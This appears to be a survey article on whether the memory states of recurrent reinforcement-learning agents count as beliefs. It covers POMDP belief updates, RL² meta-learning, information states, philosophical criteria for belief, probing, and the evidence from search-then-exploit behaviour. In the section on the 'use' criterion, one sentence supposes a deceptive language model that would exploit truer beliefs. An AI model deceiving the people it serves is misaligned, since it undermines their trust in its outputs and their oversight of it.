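# Which internal state in a learned agent counts as its belief: evidence from probing and behavioural tests of recurrent reinforcement learners

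## What is a belief state, and where could a recurrent agent keep one?

A belief state is a probability distribution over the situations an agent may be in, given everything it has observed and done so far. Control theorists developed the idea in the 1960s for systems with incomplete or unreliable sensors. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, because the agent rarely sees everything that matters to its task. Most such agents today are neural networks, and their designers usually do not build a belief state into them. But a recurrent network carries some record of its past from one moment to the next, and since about 2020 several research groups have tested whether that record amounts to a belief state in trained networks.

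### Acting without seeing everything

Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two reasons an agent can fail to tell what situation it is in. Different situations may produce the same sensor reading, as when two hallways in an office building look alike. The sensor may also be noisy, so that the same situation produces different readings at different times. In both cases the latest reading is a poor guide to action, and the agent needs memory.

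A small example that Spaan takes from Singh and colleagues shows how much memory can matter. The world has two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one of the agent's two actions moves it to the other state and earns a reward of 1, while the other leaves it in place and earns −1. The actions swap roles between the states. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. An agent that could see the state would move every time and collect a total of 10. An agent without memory that always picks the same action moves at most once and gets −1 at every later step, for a total of −8 at best. If it chooses by coin toss instead, its total averages 0. An agent that remembers only its own last action can alternate between the two actions, which earns it 8 even if its first action is wrong.

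The standard model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into artificial intelligence. It has these parts:

- a set S of environment states s, where an environment state is the full situation, including whatever the agent cannot observe;
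- a set A of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s'|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s';
- a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s;
- a set of observations o, with probabilities O(o'|s') of observing o' on arrival in s';
- a starting distribution b₀ over environment states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next environment state depends on the current one and the action, and on nothing earlier. The agent receives observations and rewards but never s itself. All it has to go on is its history, the sequence of observations, actions and rewards up to now. (Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on the action as well as on s'. Nothing hangs on this, since one can always make the last action part of the environment state.)

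### The belief update

A belief state b gives each environment state s a probability b(s). When the agent takes action a and then observes o', Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b':

b'(s') ∝ O(o'|s') Σₛ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum on the right is the predicted probability of each state s' before the new observation is taken into account. It adds up the probabilities of reaching s' from each possible previous state, weighted by how probable that previous state was. The factor O(o'|s') then gives more weight to states in which the actual observation was likely. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide every entry by their total, which makes the probabilities sum to one again. That total is the probability that the old belief gave to the observation.

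*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) uses a corridor task that is simple enough to work through by hand. The agent starts between the two ends and has to reach a goal at either the left or the right end. It observes its own position and the reward, which is 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The environment state consists of the agent's position and the side of the goal. Since the agent sees its position, only the side is uncertain, so its belief consists of two probabilities, one for "left" and one for "right". At the start these are (0.5, 0.5).

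Suppose the agent steps left, onto a cell between the corridor's two ends, and receives a reward of 0. The goal does not move, so the prediction is still (0.5, 0.5). A reward of 0 in such a cell has probability 1 wherever the goal is, so the correction multiplies both entries by 1, and the belief stays at (0.5, 0.5) until the agent reaches an end. Suppose it reaches the left end and again receives 0. This observation has probability 0 if the goal is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, so the products are 0.5 × 0 = 0 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing by their total gives (0, 1). A reward of 10 at the left end would instead give (1, 0), so either reward leaves the agent certain of the goal's location.

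The jump to certainty happens because nothing in this corridor is random. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which moves sometimes fail. Four cells lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look the same. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and the agent stays put if a wall blocks it. The agent begins with a belief of one third in each cell other than the goal. After it moves east once without seeing the goal, its belief is (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45), and after a second such move it is (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). However many times the agent moves east without seeing the goal, the probability of each of the other three cells stays above zero, because any of the moves might have failed.

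### Why the belief state is enough, and what it costs

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps everything needed for a stated purpose. The belief state is a sufficient statistic for acting optimally because the past affects the future only through the current environment state (the Markov property). If two histories lead to the same belief, then under any plan the agent might follow, every sequence of later observations and rewards is equally likely after either history, so the same plan is best after both. In the corridor, an agent that has found the goal at the right end and an agent that has found the left end empty have different histories but the same belief, (0, 1). If both are put back at the start, both should go right. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, state the same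 fact using the Q-function, which is the highest expected return available after a given history and next action. The Q-function depends on the history only through the belief.

A cruder summary, such as the single most probable environment state, is not enough in general. A lost agent may do best to ask for directions or read a map, and these actions are useful only because the agent is uncertain. If its summary contains only the most likely location, the agent cannot tell whether that location's probability is 51% or 99%.

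Because the belief captures everything about the past that matters, beliefs can serve as the states of a new, fully observable problem, the belief MDP. Its reward for taking action a in belief b is the average Σₛ b(s)R(s,a). Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the agent can really expect this reward because its beliefs come from a correct model of the environment, though they concede that it may seem to be rewarded merely for believing that it is somewhere good. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is then optimal for the original problem. They therefore divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which uses the belief to choose an action.

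The belief state is hard to compute, though. To update it, the agent needs T and O, and an agent that learns by trial and error starts with neither. For N environment states, the belief takes N − 1 numbers, and a direct update runs through every pair of old and new states. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts make about a million states and a trillion pairs. When states are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which usually has no exact solution. A common approximation is the particle filter, which represents the full distribution with a weighted set of sample states. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, a learned policy takes such a set as input.

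Choosing the best action is harder still, even when the exact belief is known. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) cites two earlier results. With a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. With an infinite horizon, it is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case. According to *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, an optimal policy most likely has no efficient step-by-step implementation, even with unlimited computation beforehand. These are worst cases, and small problems like the corridor are easy, but the worst cases explain the usual practice. According to the background section of *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deep reinforcement learning does not compute the exact belief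 and instead learns a policy that compresses the history into a vector.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network is the classic way to produce such a vector. It reads its inputs one time step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its network state h, from each step to the next. After action a and observation o' the new network state is

h' = u(h, a, o')

where the network's weights determine the function u. A further layer turns h' into probabilities for the next action. Two designs are common in this literature, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM carries two sets of numbers, its hidden units and its cell units, and the network state comprises both.

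The belief update fits the same template. Write f for the whole operation of predicting, correcting and rescaling, and it becomes

b' = f(b, a, o')

Lambrechts and colleagues compare the two equations, as do Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*. Each equation computes the new summary from only the old summary, the last action and the new observation. The agent has no other access to its past, so the summary must contain whatever it will need later. T and O completely determine f, whereas u starts out arbitrary and changes as training adjusts the weights. Each entry of b is the probability of one environment state, but a single number in h need not mean anything by itself.

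Training favours weights that earn more reward. To earn the most, an agent has to keep in its network state whatever in the history bears on future reward. The belief state contains all of that information, and its update is of a kind that a recurrent network can learn. Training might therefore push u towards imitating f, even though the training objective makes no explicit reference to probabilities or environment states. Lambrechts and colleagues give this parallel between the two updates as their reason for looking for beliefs in trained networks. Hennig and colleagues are slightly more cautious, and allow that the network may find a representation that differs from beliefs but is still sufficient for its task.

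### Agents that learn within a task

Much of the evidence comes from recurrent agents built with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In 2016 two groups independently proposed doing this with an ordinary recurrent network. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes the approach as fast reinforcement learning by means of slow reinforcement learning. A standard algorithm does the slow learning by adjusting the weights over a great many tasks, and the fast learning is whatever the trained network does within a single task. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes nearly the same design, and later work usually calls both RL².

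In each training trial, the system draws a task at random, such as a corridor with the goal on the left, and the agent attempts it for a fixed number of episodes. At every step the network receives the current observation, the agent's last action, the last reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. (Wang and colleagues omit the flag and, in their simplest tasks, add the time step number. They also use "episode" for what Duan and colleagues call a trial.) When an episode ends, the agent returns to the start but keeps its network state, which the system resets at the end of the trial. The slow algorithm maximises reward over the whole trial, so it also credits the agent for information it gathers in one episode and uses in the next.

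Wang and colleagues trained their agent on 20,000 two-armed bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. They then fixed its weights by setting the learning rate to zero, and tested it on 300 new bandits of 100 pulls each. It still adapted to each bandit, and lost less reward to wrong choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms designed for such problems. With the weights fixed, only the network state can hold what the agent has learned about the current bandit, which is why researchers look for these agents' beliefs there. When they trained the agent without the reward input, its performance fell to chance.

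### An unknown task is an unobserved part of the environment

At first sight "which task is this?" is a different sort of question from "where am I?". A change of bookkeeping removes the difference. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, write w for the task and x for the part of the situation that the agent sees, and define the environment state as the pair (x, w). The system draws w at the start of a trial and holds it fixed, while x changes according to the rules of task w. Since x is in plain view, the only open part of the belief state is the probability of each task given the history:

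p(w | history) ∝ p(w) p₀(x₀|w) ∏ₜ P(xₜ₊₁|xₜ,aₜ,w) R(rₜ|xₜ,aₜ,xₜ₊₁,w)

Here p(w) is the probability that the system draws task w, p₀ is the probability of the starting situation x₀, and the product multiplies the probabilities, under task w, of every transition and reward so far (R now stands for the probability of a reward, not its size). This is the belief update from above, applied at every step, with a transition rule that keeps w fixed. The agent's action probabilities cancel out because it chose its actions based on its history, without seeing w, which makes those probabilities the same for every task. A given history therefore yields the same belief whatever policy produced it.

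In the corridor, w is the side of the goal, so the belief (0.5, 0.5) is already a belief about the task. The belief changes more gradually in the dependent bandit of Wang and colleagues, whose two arms give a reward with probabilities p and 1 − p, so that each outcome is evidence about both. In their "easy" version, p is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. One reward from the first arm raises the probability that it is the better arm from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent then tries the second arm and gets a reward there too, the probability returns to 0.5, because the two rewards are equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

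Recasting the problem as a POMDP also explains the details of RL². In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out that the observations must include the reward, because the reward function is part of the unknown task, and that a whole trial, with all its episodes, counts as a single run of the POMDP. The end of an episode resets x but leaves w unchanged, so a belief about w should persist across episodes, as the network state does. A new trial brings a new w, so the belief should return to p(w), and this is when the system resets the network state. The same account holds when the tasks are themselves partially observable, like the mazes that Duan and colleagues show to their agent through a simulated camera, except that the belief must also cover the unseen parts of x.

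### The open question

Alver and Precup hypothesised that the LSTM in an RL² agent is the state estimator of Kaelbling and colleagues, the layer above it is the policy, and the network state is a belief about the task. They found the agent's behaviour in the corridor consistent with this hypothesis. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) calls belief-tracking the "standard reading" of what a recurrent policy's memory computes, but proposes that the network state need only carry the part of the belief on which the best action depends. Humplik and colleagues had already remarked that many tasks can be solved optimally without the full belief.

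The shared form of the two updates does not show which of these readings is right, because almost any recurrent update has the form h' = u(h, a, o'). A counter that adds one at every step has it, and so does a memory that keeps only the latest observation. Sufficiency does not settle the question either. An agent with the right belief state has all it needs to act optimally, but this does not imply that every agent that acts optimally has one. A network state must therefore meet some further condition to count as the agent's belief.

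## What would make an internal state a belief and not some other kind of memory?

Every recurrent agent keeps a summary of the past that it updates at every step and uses to choose its next action. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) call this summary an agent state in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. It can be a belief state, but it can also be a list of the last few observations. Calling a network state a belief is therefore a claim about what it contains, and the claim is informative only if the network could have stored something else.

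### Five possible contents

A variant of the dependent bandit keeps the alternatives apart. As before, arm 1 pays with probability p and arm 2 with probability 1 − p, but p can now be any number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A reward from arm 1 is evidence that p is high, and so is a missing reward from arm 2. Let a be the number of outcomes so far that favour arm 1, and b the number that favour arm 2 (so a and b now stand for counts, not for an action and a belief). The network state could then hold any of the following:

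- a verbatim record of the history, with every pull and every reward in order;
- the full belief state, a probability distribution over p. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ, which is the Beta(1 + a, 1 + b) distribution, so the two counts determine it;
- a summary sufficient for predicting reward, from which one can work out what each arm is expected to pay now and after any further outcomes. Here that also takes both counts. It would take less than the full belief if the environment contained something unobserved that never affected reward;
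- a coarser summary that is sufficient for choosing actions, in this case the difference d = a − b;
- a bare code for what to do next, known as a finite-state controller. It has a fixed number of memory states, each with an action attached, and a rule for which memory state to enter after each observation.

The difference d is enough to choose an arm because both arms are equally informative about p. The agent never has to give up reward to learn more, so the best policy is to pull whichever arm has more evidence in its favour.

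Suppose one agent has seen (a, b) = (3, 1) and another has seen (13, 11). In both cases d is 2 and the right choice is arm 1, but the beliefs differ. The expected payoff of arm 1 is the mean of the Beta distribution, (1 + a)/(2 + a + b), which is 4/6 ≈ 0.67 after (3, 1) and 14/26 ≈ 0.54 after (13, 11). The probability that arm 1 is the better arm is 0.81 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. An agent that stores only d cannot distinguish the two cases, but its expected earnings are as high as those of an agent with the full belief.

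An optimal actor may therefore lack the full belief. A network that has to estimate value needs more than d, because arm 1 is worth more after (3, 1). Lambrechts and colleagues trained networks of this kind, which output the Q-function and not just a choice of action.

What an agent has to remember also depends on its inputs. After n pulls, the expected payoff of arm 1 is 1/2 + d/(2(n + 2)). In the simplest tasks of Wang and colleagues, the agent receives the time step as an input, which gives it n. It then has to carry only d from one step to the next, because n and d together determine both counts. Without that input, it would also have to count the pulls.

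The simplest controller for this bandit has two memory states, one for each arm. It stays with an arm after a reward and switches after a failure. Averaged over all values of p, it earns 2/3 of a reward per pull after the first, compared with 3/4 for an agent that already knows which arm is better. Controllers with more memory states do better. One with 21 states counts d but stops at +10 and −10, so the same memory state can both summarise the evidence and encode the action.

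### Information states

Control theorists have a general account of which summaries are good enough. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call a summary z of the history an information state if it satisfies two conditions for every history and action:

E[reward | history, action] = E[reward | z, action]

P(next z | history, action) = P(next z | z, action)

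If z predicts both the next reward and its own next value as well as the whole history does, the best policy based on z is provably as good as the best policy based on the full history. The history itself always meets this condition, and so does the belief state in any POMDP.

Some problems allow smaller information states. If one part of a fully visible environment has no effect on reward or on the other parts, the agent can leave it out. In problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the agent needs only the average of its belief state and can ignore its uncertainty.

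A stricter version of the definition requires z to predict the next observation, so z cannot omit a visible part of the environment just because it is irrelevant. Subramanian and colleagues attribute a still stricter requirement to Adlakha and others, that z should predict the environment state. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) distinguishes similar levels and points out that ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, which learns values without a model of the environment, can produce as a by-product the level that preserves optimal values. Reward alone therefore does not directly train a network to go beyond that level.

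An example from Subramanian and colleagues shows that an agent can have the information in a belief state without having the belief. A machine wears out through a series of conditions, and its operator can see its condition only by stopping it for an inspection. The condition found at the last inspection or left by the last repair, together with the time since then, is an information state. The operator can keep track of this pair without knowing how fast machines wear out, but needs the wear probabilities to compute the belief state from it. An operator who knows only that the machine was in good condition five weeks ago has all the available evidence, but may have no opinion about how worn the machine is now.

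Trained networks will satisfy the conditions only approximately. Let ε be the largest error in predicted reward, and δ the largest distance between the true and the predicted distribution of the next z. Subramanian and colleagues' theorem then implies that over T steps, a policy that is optimal according to these predictions loses at most

2[Tε + (T − 1)ρδ]

compared with the best policy, where ρ reflects how much the estimated values differ from one z to another.

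The bound means that a good information state guarantees good choices, but the bandit shows that an agent can also choose well without one. When d is 2, the expected payoff of arm 1 is 0.75 after two pulls but only 0.51 after a hundred, so any prediction from d alone must sometimes be wrong by about 0.12. Over 100 pulls, the bound therefore allows a loss of 24 rewards or more, but the actual loss is zero.

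### Four criteria from work on language models

If neither carrying information nor leading to good choices makes an internal state a belief, a belief must meet some further condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for large language models: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The criteria apply to a candidate representation inside a model, together with a way of decoding it, such as a probe (a separate model trained to predict some quantity from the network's activity). The representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets them.

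Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. Degrees of confidence should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their real confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be supported by the model's evidence instead, but decided against it mainly because it is hard to say what a model trained on most of the internet should conclude.

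That obstacle disappears in a small POMDP, because the agent's evidence is its history and Bayes' rule gives exactly what the history supports. In single cases, it matters whether a belief is judged by its truth or by the evidence for it. After three unlucky outcomes in a row, an agent should favour the worse arm, which is a false but reasonable belief. Over many trials the two standards converge, since no forecast based on the history has a better expected score than the exact posterior.

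A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief, because the probe may be detecting a different property that coincides with the one it is meant to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. On one set of common facts, adding negated sentences lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. In a recurrent agent, the obvious confounder is the next action. Once an agent in the corridor has located the goal, "the goal is on the right" and "go right" nearly always occur together, so a probe for one may detect the other. Pairs such as (3, 1) and (13, 11), where the action is the same but the beliefs differ, can separate them.

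Coherence means that the decoded beliefs are consistent with each other. A language model's confidence in a sentence and in its negation should add up to one, and paraphrases should get the same answer. In a bandit task, some pairs of histories work like paraphrases. A reward from arm 1 and no reward from arm 2 are the same evidence about p, so they should move the decoded belief by the same amount. Probabilities that add up to one are little evidence of coherence if the probe's output layer forces them to. A better test is to train separate probes for "left" and "right" and check whether their probabilities still add up to one.

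Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also fit together over time, as they do when someone updates by Bayes' rule. They consider such requirements more controversial and think the techniques for testing them in language models are immature. The question is central for a recurrent agent, because it learns within a trial only by repeatedly updating its network state.

Uniformity requires the same decoder to work across subject matters. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since a representation that needs a new decoder for every topic is of little use to researchers. For an agent, the natural counterpart of a topic is a set of circumstances. A probe fitted to network states from the first episode should work in the second, and one fitted near the left end of the corridor should work near the right end. A probe should also work when the experimenter picks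 the actions, because the exact belief, given the history, doesn't depend on the policy that produced it.

The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as a belief when deciding what to do. This is difficult to test in a language model because its aims are unclear. As Herrmann and Levinstein observe, truer beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two models would produce different outputs. A reinforcement learner's reward function is known, so we can predict much more precisely how it should act on a belief. If an experimenter edits a corridor agent's network state so that "left" becomes "right", the agent should turn round.

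These criteria separate most of the rival contents. The counter d does well on use, but its accuracy is limited because no decoder can recover both 0.67 and 0.54 from d = 2. A verbatim record allows perfect accuracy if the decoder is powerful enough to apply Bayes' rule, but then the decoder, rather than the agent, has computed the belief.

### Must a belief be able to be wrong?

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activity in a language model to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the first two as close to their own conditions of accuracy and use, and the third as redundant, because anything that can mark a claim as true can also mark a false one as true.

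*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure, just as representation explains success. The paper argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success within a limited range of tasks, so whether a state represents correctly does not by itself explain anything. The counter d supports part of this objection. When read as a degree of confidence, it gives the wrong number for many histories, but this never makes the agent's choices worse.

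For recurrent agents, though, the condition excludes mere records. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the idea, familiar from the philosopher Fred Dretske, that a state carries the information that something is the case only if it is the case. A list of past pulls and rewards is information in this strict sense, which cannot be false. The list may contain a copying error, but it cannot be mistaken about p, because it is not about p. A belief about p is mistaken if it puts most of its weight on the wrong values, or if it is more or less confident than the evidence warrants.

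### Belief without an inner representation

Many accounts of belief do not require any particular inner state. Frank Ramsey, and later Leonard Savage, showed how to reconstruct a person's degrees of belief from preferences. Someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than if Q is true thinks P more likely than Q. If enough preferences of this kind are consistent, they determine a set of probabilities and utilities, and the probabilities are the person's degrees of belief. Donald Davidson started from both what people say and what they do, and argued that an interpreter has to assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true and coherent, because otherwise the interpreter could not make sense of them as beliefs at all.

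Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such accounts have worked well for humans. They look inside language models for practical reasons. It is unclear whether these models have preferences, their behaviour consists only of text, and their internals are completely open to inspection. Recurrent agents are just as open to inspection, but Ramsey's method suits them much better than it suits language models, because training gives them something like a preference for reward.

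Suppose, for example, that on its last pull the agent can also choose a third arm, which it knows pays out with probability 0.6. An agent that acts on the full belief chooses arm 1 after (3, 1), when it expects arm 1 to pay out with probability 0.67, but chooses the third arm after (13, 11), when its estimate for arm 1 is 0.54. An agent that stores only d has to make the same choice in both cases. On a dispositional account, being more confident in one case than in the other just means being disposed to choose differently in cases like these. If an agent only ever has two arms to choose from, and has no settled disposition towards a third, there may be no fact about whether its confidence is 0.67 or 0.54.

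In Daniel Dennett's related view, the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as an agent with beliefs and goals, and is justified in doing so if this captures real patterns in the system's behaviour. The view has inspired a mathematical theory that applies directly to recurrent networks.

### Beliefs as consistent interpretations

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider any machine that changes its state in response to inputs. An observer interprets the machine by supplying two things. One is a model of how some unobserved variable produces the inputs. The other is an interpretation map, which assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over that variable. The interpretation is consistent if the map always agrees with Bayes' rule: when an input moves the machine from one state to another, the distribution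 assigned to the new state must be the posterior that the old distribution and the input imply. (Inputs to which the old distribution gives probability zero are exempt, since Bayes' rule does not apply to them.)

Two of their examples match the bandit closely. One machine counts two kinds of input separately, and it has a consistent interpretation as inferring the unknown bias of a coin, with a Beta distribution as its belief. This is the memory that stores a and b. The other machine keeps only the difference between the counts. It also has a consistent interpretation, as deciding between two coins, one that gives the first kind of input with probability 0.75 and one with probability 0.25. Each input multiplies the odds by 3 or 1/3, so a difference of k corresponds to odds of 3ᵏ to 1.

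On this theory, an agent that stores d has beliefs, but they assume a simpler world in which p is either 0.75 or 0.25. At d = 2 the odds are 9 to 1, so the agent is 90% confident in arm 1 after both (3, 1) and (13, 11). If p can take any value, this belief is consistent but wrong, which Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow because a reasoner may be mistaken about the world or may be in a world that its reasoning doesn't suit.

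However, nothing in the counter determines the figure 0.75. If the two coins have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, as in the easy bandit of Wang and colleagues, each outcome changes the odds by a factor of 9, and d = 2 means 99% confidence. Both readings are consistent, and Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's dynamics do not determine which is correct. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also require the system's actions to be optimal given the belief attributed to it. This requirement does not distinguish the two readings in the bandit, because pulling the leading arm is optimal on both.

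The consistency requirement still rules out reading a step counter as learning about a fixed unknown task. Such a counter adds one at every step, whatever it observes. Before an observation, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each observation is, must equal the current belief. Since every observation takes the counter to the same next state, there is only one possible posterior, and it must equal the current belief, which therefore never changes.

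Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a broader result for deterministic systems, using beliefs that only distinguish possible environment states from impossible ones. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment and updating them. They interpret each agent state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it while the agent and environment stay within the acceptable set.

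The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues advise against taking this interpretation seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue. An experimenter who wants to know whether training has produced a belief will therefore learn little from showing that some interpretation exists, and would do better to measure how closely the attributed belief follows the evidence.

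### Whose posterior is the yardstick?

Most experiments compare the network state with a posterior that the experimenter computes from the true rules of the environment. This standard is useful because it is fixed in advance, so the agent can fail to match it. The drawback is that the agent never receives those rules and learns from a limited number of trials, so its beliefs may be systematically wrong but still be beliefs.

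The posterior should at least start from a prior based on the agent's training tasks. An agent that has only seen bandits with p = 0.9 or p = 0.1 should be 99% sure that p is 0.9 after two outcomes in favour of arm 1. If the experimenter then tests it on a bandit with p = 0.6, that belief is false, but the agent's training and history support it. Scoring it against a posterior that starts from a uniform prior over p would count correct inference as an error.

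Measuring an agent only against its own posterior is too lenient, because the experimenter can usually find some prior and model that fit. A reasonable procedure is to start with the exact posterior for the training tasks and explain any mismatch by a specific alternative, such as a different prior, a smaller set of hypotheses or gradual forgetting. That alternative can then be fitted to some histories and tested on others. The two-coin reading of d can be tested this way, because it implies that the decoded confidence is the same after (3, 1) and (13, 11).

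### When the designer labels the state

A designer can also try to build a belief into the network. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) adapts RWKV, a recurrent architecture, so that the policy and the value estimate depend on two outputs of the recurrent memory, a "location statistic" μ and an "uncertainty statistic" Σ. In the general design, both are learned functions of the memory, and the basic training objective rewards good actions and good value estimates, not making Σ measure uncertainty. Σ could therefore encode something else, such as the number of steps so far.

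The labels are better justified in Xiao's pilot experiment, where μ and Σ come from a running mean and a running measure of uncertainty. In each episode, the agent has to guess whether a hidden value is +1 or −1. It sees the value plus random noise, and the amount of noise is also hidden and varies between episodes. The reward is 1 for a correct guess, −1 for a wrong guess, and −0.05 for each step of waiting.

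Even a true running mean is not yet a belief about the label, because the same mean can imply different probabilities. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both labels are equally likely at first, an average observation of 0.5 implies a 73% probability that the label is +1 after one observation and 98% after four. The agent has to combine the mean with the noise level and the number of observations, and whether it does so depends on the rest of the network.

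The labelled state made little difference to performance. Over three training runs, the agent with the labelled state had an average return of 0.919, compared with 0.924 for a recurrent agent with an unlabelled summary and 0.909 for an agent without memory. With more noise than in training, the agent with the labelled state scored highest, at 0.650, compared with 0.643 for the unlabelled recurrent agent and 0.630 for the agent without memory, but the gap between the two recurrent agents is smaller than the variation between runs. Xiao also trained a version whose μ and Σ had to match the mean and variance of the true posterior over the label. It scored 0.921 under the training conditions but only 0.634 under the heavier noise, and Xiao suggests that it was too specialised to its training.

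A designer's label has some bearing on whether an internal state counts as a belief. Virgo and colleagues leave open that the designer's intention might decide between several consistent interpretations of the same machine. But it can decide only between interpretations that the machine's dynamics already allow. If Σ stayed the same however much evidence the agent had seen, it would not be the agent's uncertainty, even if the designer called it that.

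## What does it show when an agent searches first and then goes straight to the goal?

The oldest evidence that RL² agents have beliefs about their task comes from a pattern in their test-time behaviour called search-then-exploit, in which an agent explores until it finds the goal or the better option, and from then on goes straight to it. Bayes-optimal agents, which update their belief state exactly and choose the actions with the highest expected return, often behave like this. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver first accelerates and brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, although this takes time in the first episode. Several researchers have inferred a belief from this kind of behaviour, but the inference is sound only if other kinds of memory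 would make the agent behave differently.

### Mazes and platform games

Duan and colleagues reported the pattern in their camera-view mazes. They trained the agent on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes of up to 250 steps in each. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. In tests on 1,000 new mazes, it reached the target in over 99% of episodes, taking an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The second route was no longer than the first in 91.7% of the mazes. For an agent that remembered nothing, this would be true in only about half of them, because its two attempts would differ only by luck.

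The agent usually went back to the target in the second episode, but occasionally it forgot where the target was and explored again. In mazes larger than those it had trained on, the average route shortened only from 180.1 steps in the first episode to 151.8 in the second, and the second route was as short as the first or shorter in 71.4% of cases. All these figures come from the best of several training runs, which varied greatly in quality.

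Duan and colleagues also let the agent continue for three more episodes in the same maze. In the small mazes, its routes became slightly longer again, at 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps. The maze and target had not changed, so an exact belief could only have become better informed. But each training trial had ended after two episodes, so the network had never been rewarded for keeping the information longer.

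Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in two video games, one where the agent has to reach a coin and one where it has to unlock doors to reach a gem. After training on 100,000 levels, their RL² agent explored an unfamiliar level in the first episode and took a direct path in the second. Agents trained on too few levels did not do this.

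These results are good evidence of memory. At the start of the second episode, the agent cannot work out which turns lead to the target from its view, last action and last reward, so its network state must carry some information about the route or the target's location. The results are weaker evidence about how the state encodes this information.

### The comparison between RL² and RL¹

Alver and Precup (2021) test their belief-state hypothesis by comparing an ordinary RL² agent, an LSTM with 48 units, with a variant they call RL¹. They reset RL¹'s network state after every episode, which prevents it from learning across episodes, but from the second episode on they make such learning unnecessary by adding a label identifying the task to each observation. They reason that if the two agents perform alike, RL²'s network state must be supplying what RL¹ gets from the label, a belief about the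 current task.

They ran this comparison on two tasks. One is a dependent bandit in which p is either 0 or 1, so one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. Each trial has 10 pulls, and each pull counts as an episode. Both agents picked an arm at random on the first pull and the rewarding arm on the other nine, for an average total reward of 9.5. The other task is the corridor, with two episodes per trial. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and walked directly to it in the second, averaging 15.5 steps to the goal. The results are averages over 20 training runs and 100 test rollouts. The agents' learning curves were also similar, and Alver and Precup conclude that the results confirm their hypothesis.

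Part of the agreement was inevitable, because any two agents that master this bandit will have the same score, whatever they store. No agent that starts without knowing the task can average more than 9.5, and this limit also applies to RL¹ because it gets its label only after the first pull.

The comparison also begins too late to test whether RL² represents uncertainty. During the first episode, when the goal's location is still unknown, RL¹ has no label and works just like RL². From the second episode on, the location is known, and RL¹ receives it as a fact, such as "the goal is on the left", with no probabilities. If RL² does equally well, its memory is as useful as that fact, but this does not show that it could represent "probably on the left".

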